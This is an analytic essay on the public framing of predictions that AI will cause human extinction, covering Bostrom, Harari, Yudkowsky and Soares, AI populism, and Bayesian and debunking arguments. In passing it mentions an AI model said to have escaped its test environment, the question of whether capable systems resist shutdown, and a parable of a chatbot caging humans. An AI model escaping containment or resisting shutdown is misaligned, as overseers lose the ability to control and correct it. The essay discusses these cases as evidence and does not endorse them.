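Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when the university's press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes the book as dense but a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute advertised the book with praise from both men, placed above a recommendation from the AI research pioneer Nils Nilsson.

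Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). The endorsements probably helped sell Bostrom's book, but nobody can say by how much, because AI was also advancing quickly at the time.

Famous readers such as Musk and Gates drew the debate away from Bostrom's own argument. Brundage complains that many opinion pieces tried to refute Musk and Gates by pointing to the weakness of existing AI. One *Popular Science* headline read "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Bostrom had argued that capable systems might be decades away and that making them safe could take just as long, so the weakness of AI in 2015 did not refute him.

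That headline set two elites against each other, and in 2015 the technical experts were mostly sceptical. Khatchadourian found that the people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran a leading research institute, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". The *Popular Science* article quoted Yoshua Bengio, who thought that AI research might run into a wall of complexity. Bengio signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so a reader who deferred to him would have doubted the prediction in 2015 and taken it seriously eight years later.

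Bostrom was cautious. He wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes, and he rarely makes concrete predictions. He proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but also hard to apply, because Bostrom said little about which technologies he meant. Such advice suits people who fund research or run laboratories, and Bostrom gave talks at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. Even so, his Oxford institute closed in 2024, according to his website.

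### Harari, welcomed at Davos and attacked online

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, reached far more readers than Bostrom. His publisher, Penguin Random House, says his books have sold 45 million copies in 65 languages. *Sapiens*, his history of humankind, ends by suggesting that technology may soon redesign the species. According to a *New Yorker* profile, he told Israel's president that there would be no *Homo sapiens* in two hundred years because "there will be something else".

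Harari predicted that technology would turn people into something else, not that AI would kill them. In *Nexus* (2024), he worries mainly about manipulation. The Taipei Times (2024) quotes his argument that prophets, poets and politicians have always used language to reshape society, and that computers are now learning to do the same.

Leaders welcomed Harari. In 2018 he spoke on the main stage of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. He dined with Twitter's chief executive and visited Mark Zuckerberg's house. Magzter's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* recounts that Bill Gates supplied a blurb for *Sapiens* and that Zuckerberg promoted it. History News Network finds this odd, since Harari thinks Silicon Valley is undermining democracy. The *New Yorker* profile's explanation is that executives would rather worry about the distant future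 than rewrite their privacy policies. For years Harari also asked nothing specific of leaders. When an interviewer asked how governments should respond to the threats he described, he said he did not know and that his team was very careful about endorsing any petition.

Harari has a very different reputation among some populists. In November 2023 an Instagram video introduced him as the "lead adviser" to the World Economic Forum and accused him of planning to pacify "useless people" with drugs and video games. Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, traced the clip to a March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which the Forum had nothing to do with. The video left out the context of Harari's remarks. Kahneman had asked what would happen to society as machines made people superfluous, and Harari replied that he had no solution.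 He offered "just a wild guess" that many people would turn to drugs and computer games, which he said was already happening. He then compared the situation to 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was creating an urban working class that nobody knew what to do with.

Other posts also took Harari's words out of context. The Journal examined a Facebook image in which he appeared to admit that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". He said this in an interview while contrasting today's economy with the twentieth century, when Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers. A few minutes later he called the prospect dystopian and suggested paying people to raise children and build communities. Logically Facts' *False* (2022) describes a YouTube comedian's edit of his 2018 Davos speech. The edit made him seem to favour controlling people by "organism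 hacking", when he was warning that an elite might do it.

Harari does not work for the World Economic Forum. AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* cites a spokesman who said Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee. Powerful people do listen to him, as his attackers say, but he does not speak for them. Many of his attackers connect him with the Great Reset, a conspiracy theory that global elites used the pandemic to seize power and reduce the population. Tulp's *Davos conspiracy theories* (2023) reports a researcher's view that such theories had reached the mainstream.

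Many people who share these clips seem to accept Harari's forecast that machines will make most people superfluous, and to treat it as a confession of what the elite intends. Someone who thinks this way could tell a pollster that AI is likely to destroy humanity and mean that powerful people will use it to do so. The fact-checks don't measure how many people think this way. Users had shared the Facebook image only hundreds of times, far fewer than the number of books Harari has sold.

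Harari had been reluctant to sign statements, but by October 2025 he had signed one calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists him among the signatories with Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Two years earlier, Beck had published a book about the Great Reset.

### Yudkowsky and Soares go to the public

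Scott Alexander, the blogger whose readers took part in the 2016 persuasion experiment, was once deciding which AI safety groups should receive grants. In a review on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he recalls asking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute why he should fund it when other groups had Harvard graduates, or Hinton as a spokesman. The institute answered "moral clarity".

Alexander describes two camps. Most people in AI safety put the risk of catastrophe somewhere between 5% and 30%. They want honest companies, better research and gradual preparation, and they think a moderate tone keeps universities, industry and governments willing to listen. Alexander estimates that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute puts the risk at 95% or more, and it regards such measures as hopelessly weak. It thinks the public is tired of carefully tested language and might rise up against AI if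 somebody made the case plainly. Alexander believes both camps are sincere, but notes that each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies the institute's theory. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credits Soares with much of the work of making Yudkowsky's long-winded and polarising style readable. In one of the book's parables, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting becomes superintelligent, cages humans and makes them talk to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

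Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the best-books lists of *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, but reviewers disagreed about its argument. Collier, who knows the AI safety debate well, found the book more accessible than their earlier work but less coherent in *More Was Possible*. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as third-rate science fiction with poor technical analysis. Even so, the reviewer thought Yudkowsky too important to ignore, since he had helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder and Sam Altman has also credited him with an important role. Yudkowsky had therefore helped start some of the institutions he was bypassing by appealing to the public.

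*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is only partly populist. The "anyone" in its title includes a well-meaning government, and its remedy depends on governments enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want public pressure because they think politicians will not act without it.

They may also want a different future from many of their new allies. Arc's reviewer observes that they think safe superintelligence would eventually be desirable and that they play down their transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human biological limits. Bannon's programme, by contrast, has an editor, Joe Allen, whose job is to report critically on transhumanism. The two sides can agree to stop AI now, but they would disagree about whether to resume once it was safe.

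| Author | Audience | Tone | Remedy | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Academics, then technology executives | Abstract and tentative | Slow dangerous technologies, speed up protective ones | Praise from Musk and Gates, doubt from many AI researchers |
| Harari (2011 onwards) | General readers and heads of government | Calm and sweeping | None at first, then new institutions and a ban on superintelligence | Popular with leaders and executives, a villain in conspiracy theories |
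| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | The general public | Blunt and close to certain | Immediate worldwide halt | Bestseller with sharply divided reviews |

In *Nexus*, Harari proposes institutions where, according to Australian Book Review, people and computers would work together to check that new algorithms are safe and fair.

### AI populism

In April 2026, shortly after the attacks on Altman's home, the journalist Jasmine Sun defined AI populism in her newsletter, jasmi.news, as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires are forcing the technology on the public to cut jobs and watch people more closely. They do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful or whether driverless cars are safer.

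This definition does not include extinction. Someone could be an AI populist because of electricity bills and regard extinction talk as another boast by billionaires. Sun's examples include campaigns against data centres and artists hunting for colleagues who secretly use AI. She also mentions Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data centre. He woke to find that someone had fired 13 shots at his home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

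The man who firebombed Altman's home did connect the two ideas. Sun quotes an essay in which he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with the lives of his readers and their children, and said they were "almost nothing like you". His claim about extinction resembled those of mainstream campaigners, but he added a populist portrayal of AI executives as villains.

The same statements can support either framing. According to Sun, one of Sanders's most popular videos about AI consists largely of executives talking about human obsolescence, lost jobs and AI out of control. An admirer of Altman could treat those clips as expert testimony, while Sanders presents them as an admission of guilt. Both readings are possible because the developers' behaviour is puzzling. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to reduce global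 risks, asked Sun about AI developers who talk about threats to all of humanity, have no solution, and build the technology anyway.

Sun may be making AI populism sound more organised than it is. In *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, precariatmusings doubts that most people are forming a new worldview about AI, and argues that they already resented the rich and AI is the latest reason. Sun herself thinks politicians attach AI to whatever they already wanted, such as a billionaire tax. If precariatmusings is right, hostility to AI companies should rise and fall with hostility to other large companies, whereas Sun's account implies that AI populists would go on opposing AI even if they stopped resenting banks and insurers.

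### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute organised the day around 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both men warned of potentially catastrophic risks and attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast.

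The alliance fits the philosopher Ernesto Laclau's theory of populism. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* summarises his view that populists create "a people" by linking separate unmet demands against a common elite enemy. The speakers and guests in Washington, few of whom would have shared a platform on any other subject, included the president of a teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, senators from both parties and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

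Sanders and Bannon agreed on little beyond the danger and the people to blame. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until scientists had developed safety rules, and he wanted a treaty with China. Bannon wanted Trump to take executive action because he thought legislation would take too long. He also wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and cut off the exchange of chips and knowledge, which would make Sanders's treaty much harder to negotiate.

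Bannon also accepted the danger but distrusted the people warning about it. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* quotes him accusing the companies of trying to "cover up the danger" and of exploiting the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". Both charges can be true, since a company can play down its product's risks and still welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. He told the audience "We're not doomers", so he evidently thought the label would hurt him.

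Some conservatives had already reached a similar view. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who helped Beck write his book on the Great Reset was surprised that Sanders's fears matched his own. He described the real conflict as citizens against "the systems built to control them". He listed lost jobs, lost privacy and the power of technology companies as his fears, but was also wary of new regulation because he distrusts sweeping government action. Shared hostility to Silicon Valley is therefore only weak evidence that left and right agree about extinction.

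Trump offered conservatives a different populist position, calling the danger a hoax and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Bannon also asks the public to rely on Trump instead of experts or Congress, but he wants Trump to act against the danger.

### A preoccupation of the rich

The charge that extinction is a rich person's worry predates the recent warnings. In 2015 Jaron Lanier, a technologist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion, and that people were using an end-of-days story to cope with being human. Critics could also point to Bostrom's past. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online group whose members hoped to defeat death, upload their minds to computers and colonise the universe, and he later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

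Becker extends the criticism to Silicon Valley as a whole. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, he considers Silicon Valley's dream of an endlessly growing society in space, served by superintelligent AI, implausible and morally troubling. Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) notes that Becker opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. People who expect paradise from AI and people who expect doom both assume that AI will become almost unlimited in power, so someone who finds the paradise absurd has a reason to doubt the doom too.

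That is a reasonable objection to the premise about capability, but it is weaker now than when Khatchadourian wrote, long before the Hugging Face incident, that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. An AI could be dangerous without building an empire in space, and a person can believe that AI will kill everyone without wanting to live forever. The charge is also out of date about who worries. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects than people on higher incomes.

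Critics on the left also claim that extinction talk helps AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are. Becker's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares in *The Atlantic* was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", a term for sincere people who serve someone else's cause without realising it. Karpf warmly recommends the review in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*.

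The usual reply is that many of the people who warn have nothing to sell. The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, including eight Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell. Former members of Congress also signed, and O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex did too. Most of these people would gain nothing from a rise in the value of an AI company. Having no stake does not make someone an expert, though, so the scientists' signatures are much stronger evidence than Prince Harry's.

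This reply answers the accusation of marketing but not Becker's, because a useful idiot by definition has no stake. The better answer to Becker is that the warnings may not help the companies. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the surge of investment in AI, and the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop the companies' most important work. Becker's charge fits an executive who warns of extinction and asks for light regulation far better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares.

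### Effective altruism and the charge of a pretext

Conservatives who see these predictions as a pretext often blame effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the ways of spending money that do the most good. Its wealthy donors, most prominently the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have funded much of the research on AI safety. In 2023 *Politico* reported that a group he backed was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, so the suspicion that rich donors have influenced policy has some basis.

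In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was shaping regulation to its own advantage. Moskovitz and some other donors in the movement were early investors in Anthropic, which made the accusation easier to believe. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of using the language of effective altruism to strong-arm the military, after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Hegseth, like Sacks, was complaining that unelected people were using morality to gain control.

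Sacks's accusation is a stronger objection to rules that established companies help to write than to the campaign for a ban on superintelligence. A costly testing regime could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals that cannot afford it, but the ban that the 2025 statement demanded would stop Anthropic along with everyone else.

Billionaires such as Andreessen also paid for the opposite campaign. Even the anti-elite event in Washington had a link to a billionaire, because its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, had distributed the $10 million that Musk gave for AI safety research in 2015. Whether an author's money or motives put people off is a separate question from whether they bear on the truth of a prediction.

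### Whether framing changes belief

Nearly all the evidence about these framings comes from texts and speeches, which show how people present the prediction but reveal little about who comes to believe it. Harari has sold tens of millions of books, but nobody seems to have compared his readers' opinions before and after reading. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares may have bought their book because they were already worried. Collier, who reviewed the book, admitted that she could not guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. The results of Soares's talk at Harvard do not separate the effect of his framing from that of his argument.

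Public events are also hard to interpret. Conservatives heard Trump call the danger a hoax and Bannon call it real in the same week, so even a clear change in their opinions would not have shown which message had worked.

A cleaner test would give every reader the same argument that AI will cause human extinction and change only the opening paragraph. One group would read that leading scientists fear AI, another that billionaires are taking the risk without asking anyone, and a third would read the argument with no opening. The experimenter would measure readers' distrust of elites beforehand, because those who already distrust elites should be most persuaded by the populist opening and may discount the scientists.

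The experimenter should also ask separately how likely people think extinction is and whether they support restrictions on AI. A story about reckless billionaires could easily make people angrier at the companies and more supportive of a ban without making them think extinction any more likely. Campaigners would count that as a success, but the populist framing would have changed people's policy views without changing their belief in the prediction.

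## Whether the causes of a belief count against it

Sceptics often explain why people believe AI will end humanity and then conclude that it won't. They say that the people giving the warnings benefit from them, that every earlier prediction of doom was wrong, or that the prediction resembles a religious apocalypse. Believers reason the same way when they attribute other people's disbelief to denial.

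### Debunking arguments

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* sets out a standard form, following the philosopher Guy Kahane. Applied to the extinction prediction, it has four steps:

1. Fear, status or money causes people to believe that AI will kill everyone.
2. Such causes do not track the truth, meaning that they would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
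3. People who learn that they would hold a belief whether or not it was true should give it up.
4. People should therefore give up the belief that AI will kill everyone.

The paper's example is a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. A man who learns that he has the virus can no longer trust that belief, but he would be foolish to decide that sunlight is harmless, because it does cause skin cancer. He should go back to the medical evidence. Likewise, a successful debunking argument removes a reason to believe the prediction but gives no reason to think it false.

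The first two steps also need evidence, because the cause of a belief can be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Similarly, an engineer might fear AI because she read about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Her fear helps cause her belief, but a real event caused the fear. The argument is much stronger against someone whose fear comes from *The Terminator*.

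Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists motives for warning about AI doom in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Some are the familiar commercial ones of attracting investors and getting governments to burden competitors. He adds that fear can also bring people attention, a chance to play the saviour, or customers for services that help companies comply with new rules. Ng also describes a gradual process in which someone makes a mild warning, enjoys the praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it.

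Most of these are reasons to say that AI is dangerous, and someone could have them without believing it. An entrepreneur who warns of extinction only to impress investors is lying, so a debunking argument, which applies to sincere beliefs, doesn't apply. The gradual process could mislead a sincere person, but Ng's only evidence for it is that he has seen it happen. He concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and says that the substance of the arguments should matter most.

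Believers can make the same argument against disbelief, with denial, profit and wishful thinking in place of fear, status and money. Nobody wants to believe that their children will be killed. An engineer with shares in an AI company has an extra reason not to believe it, and a scientist who has dismissed the danger for ten years will find it as hard to back down as any alarmist. All of these people might dismiss the danger even if it were real. Ng himself strongly supports open-source AI, which safety rules could restrict, though he says so openly. A reader who accepts both arguments would have to discount confident people on both sides and return to the technical case.

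### How much a warning is worth

A reader who has to rely on other people's word can use Bayes's rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change a probability, to work out how much those people's motives matter. As the philosopher Thomas explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

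Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI would kill everyone, and then hears leading researchers warn that it would. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how likely researchers would be to give such warnings if AI would kill everyone, and how likely they would be to do so if it would not.

| How often researchers warn | Dangerous worlds with warnings | Safe worlds with warnings | Probability of danger after a warning |
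|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as often if the danger is real (60% against 20%) | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 30 in 220, about 14% |
| Equally often either way (20%) | 10 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 10 in 200, or 5% |

The second row shows the effect of a completely successful debunking argument. If Ng's incentives would produce just as many warnings in a safe world as in a dangerous one, hearing a warning should leave the reader at 5%. Suspecting that the September warnings were marketing therefore gives the reader no reason to go below 5%, unless researchers somehow give more warnings when there is no danger.

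Reassurance works the same way. If experts are half as likely to reassure the public when the danger is real as when it is not, their reassurance should lower the 5% estimate to about 2.6%. Reassurance from an executive who would reassure investors either way should not lower it at all.

A second warning counts as much as the first only if it is independent. Two independent warnings, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise the probability to about 32%. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company and had probably read the same papers, so their support for Coxon was weaker evidence than three independent warnings. People who argue about the researchers' motives are arguing about how much more likely a warning is if the danger is real, which nobody can measure because there is only one world to observe.

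### Two hundred failed prophecies

Some sceptics argue from the record of failed predictions rather than from believers' motives. *Memetic Judo #1* describes their argument as an induction that new predictions of human extinction are dubious because earlier ones never came true, and calls it valid but weak. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and argues that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from technology should start there.

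A starting probability of exactly zero cannot be right, because Bayes's rule multiplies the starting probability, so no evidence could ever raise it above zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 200 failed prophecies, it gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance, or about 0.5%. But it gives the same chance to a physicist's forecast and to a date from the Mayan calendar, so counting failures cannot replace examining the reasons for each prediction.

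The philosopher Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, gives some weight to the record of past doomsday predictions, because people enjoy stories about the end of the world and may be too ready to accept one that experts present as fact. But he doubts that most people who repeat such predictions really believe them. In May 2012 an Ipsos poll found that one person in seven worldwide thought the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Even among the Millerites, a nineteenth-century American movement that expected the Second Coming, there are only a few reports of people abandoning their businesses.

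Experts who predict catastrophe may be different. Levy judges them by the quality of their evidence and by whether they act as if they believe it. Climate scientists meet both tests, since their work survives hostile scrutiny and some have decided not to have children. Relatively few experts accepted the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass starvation, and almost none predicted an ice age in the 1970s, so these popular examples of experts being wrong are weaker than they look. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict an AI catastrophe. Coxon acted on his belief by giving up his job, but so did any Millerites who closed their shops, which is why the quality of the evidence matters more.

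On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a cruder version of the argument, that people once feared coffee and were wrong. One example shows only that a warning can be mistaken, which nobody disputes. Alexander suggests that people use the example to remind listeners of all the other scares that came to nothing. The reminder works partly because of the availability heuristic, and it brings to mind only the warnings that failed.

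### If nobody is left to record it

Believers sometimes reply that a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any list of such predictions must consist entirely of failures, however great the danger. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made a scientific version of this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), claiming that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. In an earlier paper, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, our existence cannot rule out even a universe in which catastrophe typically sterilises each region of space every thousand years.

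Thomas argues that this is a mistake. In one of his examples, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because David chose only people who had already survived to 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence that the diet was healthy.

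Thomas thinks humanity's record of survival is informative because nobody picked out Earth for having inhabitants who survived. He imagines a Martian, in no danger herself, who studies the history of volcanic eruptions on Earth. She would conclude from humanity's long survival that eruptions capable of wiping it out are rare, and he argues that people on Earth should conclude the same.

The believers' reply therefore works against the list of prophecies but not against the record of survival. Once we know that people are still here, learning that 200 predictions of their end were wrong adds nothing. But their long survival is evidence that the dangers they faced were small.

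Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated limits on the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. A species with a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction every year would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. In their simplest model, accounting for the fact that only survivors can make this calculation raised the limits by no more than a factor of two. If extinctions were very frequent, only a species that developed science unusually fast would survive long enough to study its past, so it would find that it had existed for only a short time.

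A chance of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.01% a decade, and Hubinger's figure of 10% is nearly 900 times as high. That gap would be a strong objection if AI were a natural hazard, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can give no similar guarantee about risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* similarly argues that new apocalyptic weapons were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century that began in 184,500 BC. People have survived 200,000 years of volcanoes and about 80 years of nuclear weapons, but they have never faced AI systems that can out-plan them at everything.

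### Prophecies about technology

Many who believe AI will end humanity would say that an engineer's forecast has little in common with a preacher's date for the end of the world, so the failure of one is not evidence about the other. Sceptics can answer with failed secular forecasts. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation back to the First World War. The table is based on his account.

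| When the fear spread | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s and 1930s | Ever more destructive weapons, usually unspecified, would wipe out civilisation | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War |
| 1950s | "Cobalt bombs" would make the whole Earth radioactive | Nobody built one |
| From 1968 | Overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s | Food became more plentiful |
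| From 1972 | Industry would exhaust its raw materials and poison the world | Materials became more abundant, and rich countries cleaned up their pollution |
| 1980s | Smoke from a nuclear war would block the sun and cause famine | There was no nuclear war |

Only some of these forecasts were plainly wrong, such as Ehrlich's prediction of a famine in the 1970s. The predictions about cobalt bombs and nuclear winter depended on a war that never happened, so they remain untested. Governments made industry filter its waste, probably in part because of warnings about pollution, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. Most of these fears were also about the end of civilisation, a less extreme outcome than extinction.

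Landau-Taylor's best point is that forecasters move too easily from saying a disaster is possible to saying it will come soon. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities, but civilisation survived. Similarly, the five-step argument about AI could be sound even if Hubinger's timeline of a decade is far too short. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits and checking every step.

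### The likeness to religious apocalypse

Thelot thinks the warnings' resemblance to religion is reason enough to discount them. Thelot says religious stories about the end of the world usually have six stages, and matches each to a part of the AI story: a corrupt world (imperfect human bodies), a prophecy (forecasts of superintelligence), a time of suffering (mass unemployment), a crisis that threatens everyone (an AI that escapes control), a rescue (a researcher who makes it safe) and a paradise (an age of abundance). Thelot concludes that the AI prophecies are no different from the old ones, and that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than for policy.

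The likeness to religious stories of salvation may well explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Astronomers do track asteroids, and an asteroid headed for Earth would make a familiar story, but that would be no reason to ignore it. The comparison also fits hopes for a technological paradise better than it fits the extinction prediction, in which everyone dies, believers and unbelievers alike.

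Critics who compare AI researchers to a doomsday cult often have *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) in mind. Leon Festinger wrote it with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, a year before he published his theory of cognitive dissonance. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers before the flood. Festinger and his colleagues joined the group, pretending to believe. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts.

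In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to argue that this story is largely false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. They had sent letters to magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to join. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up.

The researchers had also interfered. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he told a leading member, Charles Laughead, that his faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead answered with a passionate speech about keeping faith, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then told the group that his doubts were gone, and only afterward Martin wrote the message that explained away the failure. Other researchers studied a Pentecostal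 group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, and found that failed predictions mostly weakened belief or recruitment.

Kelly may go too far. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, and he doubts that the book's flaws weaken the theory of dissonance much. Martin went on channelling aliens under the name Sister Thedra. She also suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual, and later conceded that nobody can predict exact dates. Both accounts could be right if people give up the date but keep the outlook behind it. Landau-Taylor sees a similar pattern in secular fears, in which most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years and a few stay worried.

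People who expect an AI catastrophe could behave the same way, especially if they avoid committing to a date. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives none. The forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* had to explain that 2027 was only the year they had thought most likely. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That is a fair criticism of the prediction as a whole, but people can test parts of the argument, such as whether more capable systems try harder to avoid shutdown. If Coxon's former colleagues are wrong about this decade, their reaction in 2030 will show how people cope with being wrong, but it will not show whether the technical argument was sound.

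### Small chances of vast harm

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that people should take the danger seriously even if it is improbable. The worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. Institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack would be so harmful. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person would be worse.

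Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but NASA officials dismissed the advice with contempt. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual chance at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than that of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

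By that standard, a reader who starts with an estimate of 5% should be worried before hearing any warning, since 5% is 500,000 times the limit. A debunking argument that discredited every researcher would not change that estimate. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger aside. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing it as "fearmongering" in a 2023 editorial that also questioned the scientists' motives.

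The usual objection is that this principle would let anyone demand attention for a wild fear by making the imagined harm big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However unlikely the mugger is to pay, he can always promise enough to make the gamble look worthwhile. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that people should rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

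Expertise is the stronger part of that reply, because anyone can claim a high probability, and doomsday preachers usually claim certainty. Warnings about the Mayan calendar would have been just as common whether or not the world was about to end, so by Bayes's rule they should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Warnings from people who build AI are more informative, and so are reassurances from the many AI experts who disagree with them.

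How much evidence to require should also depend on what people are being asked to do. Price wants institutions that can assess the danger, which would be a small expense compared with the possible loss. Halting AI development would have much greater drawbacks, including any delay to medical discoveries, and Ng argues that exaggerated fear is itself harmful. A ban therefore requires stronger evidence than further study does, just as doctors need stronger evidence to operate on a patient with chest pain than to examine one.

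## How to judge predictions about the far future

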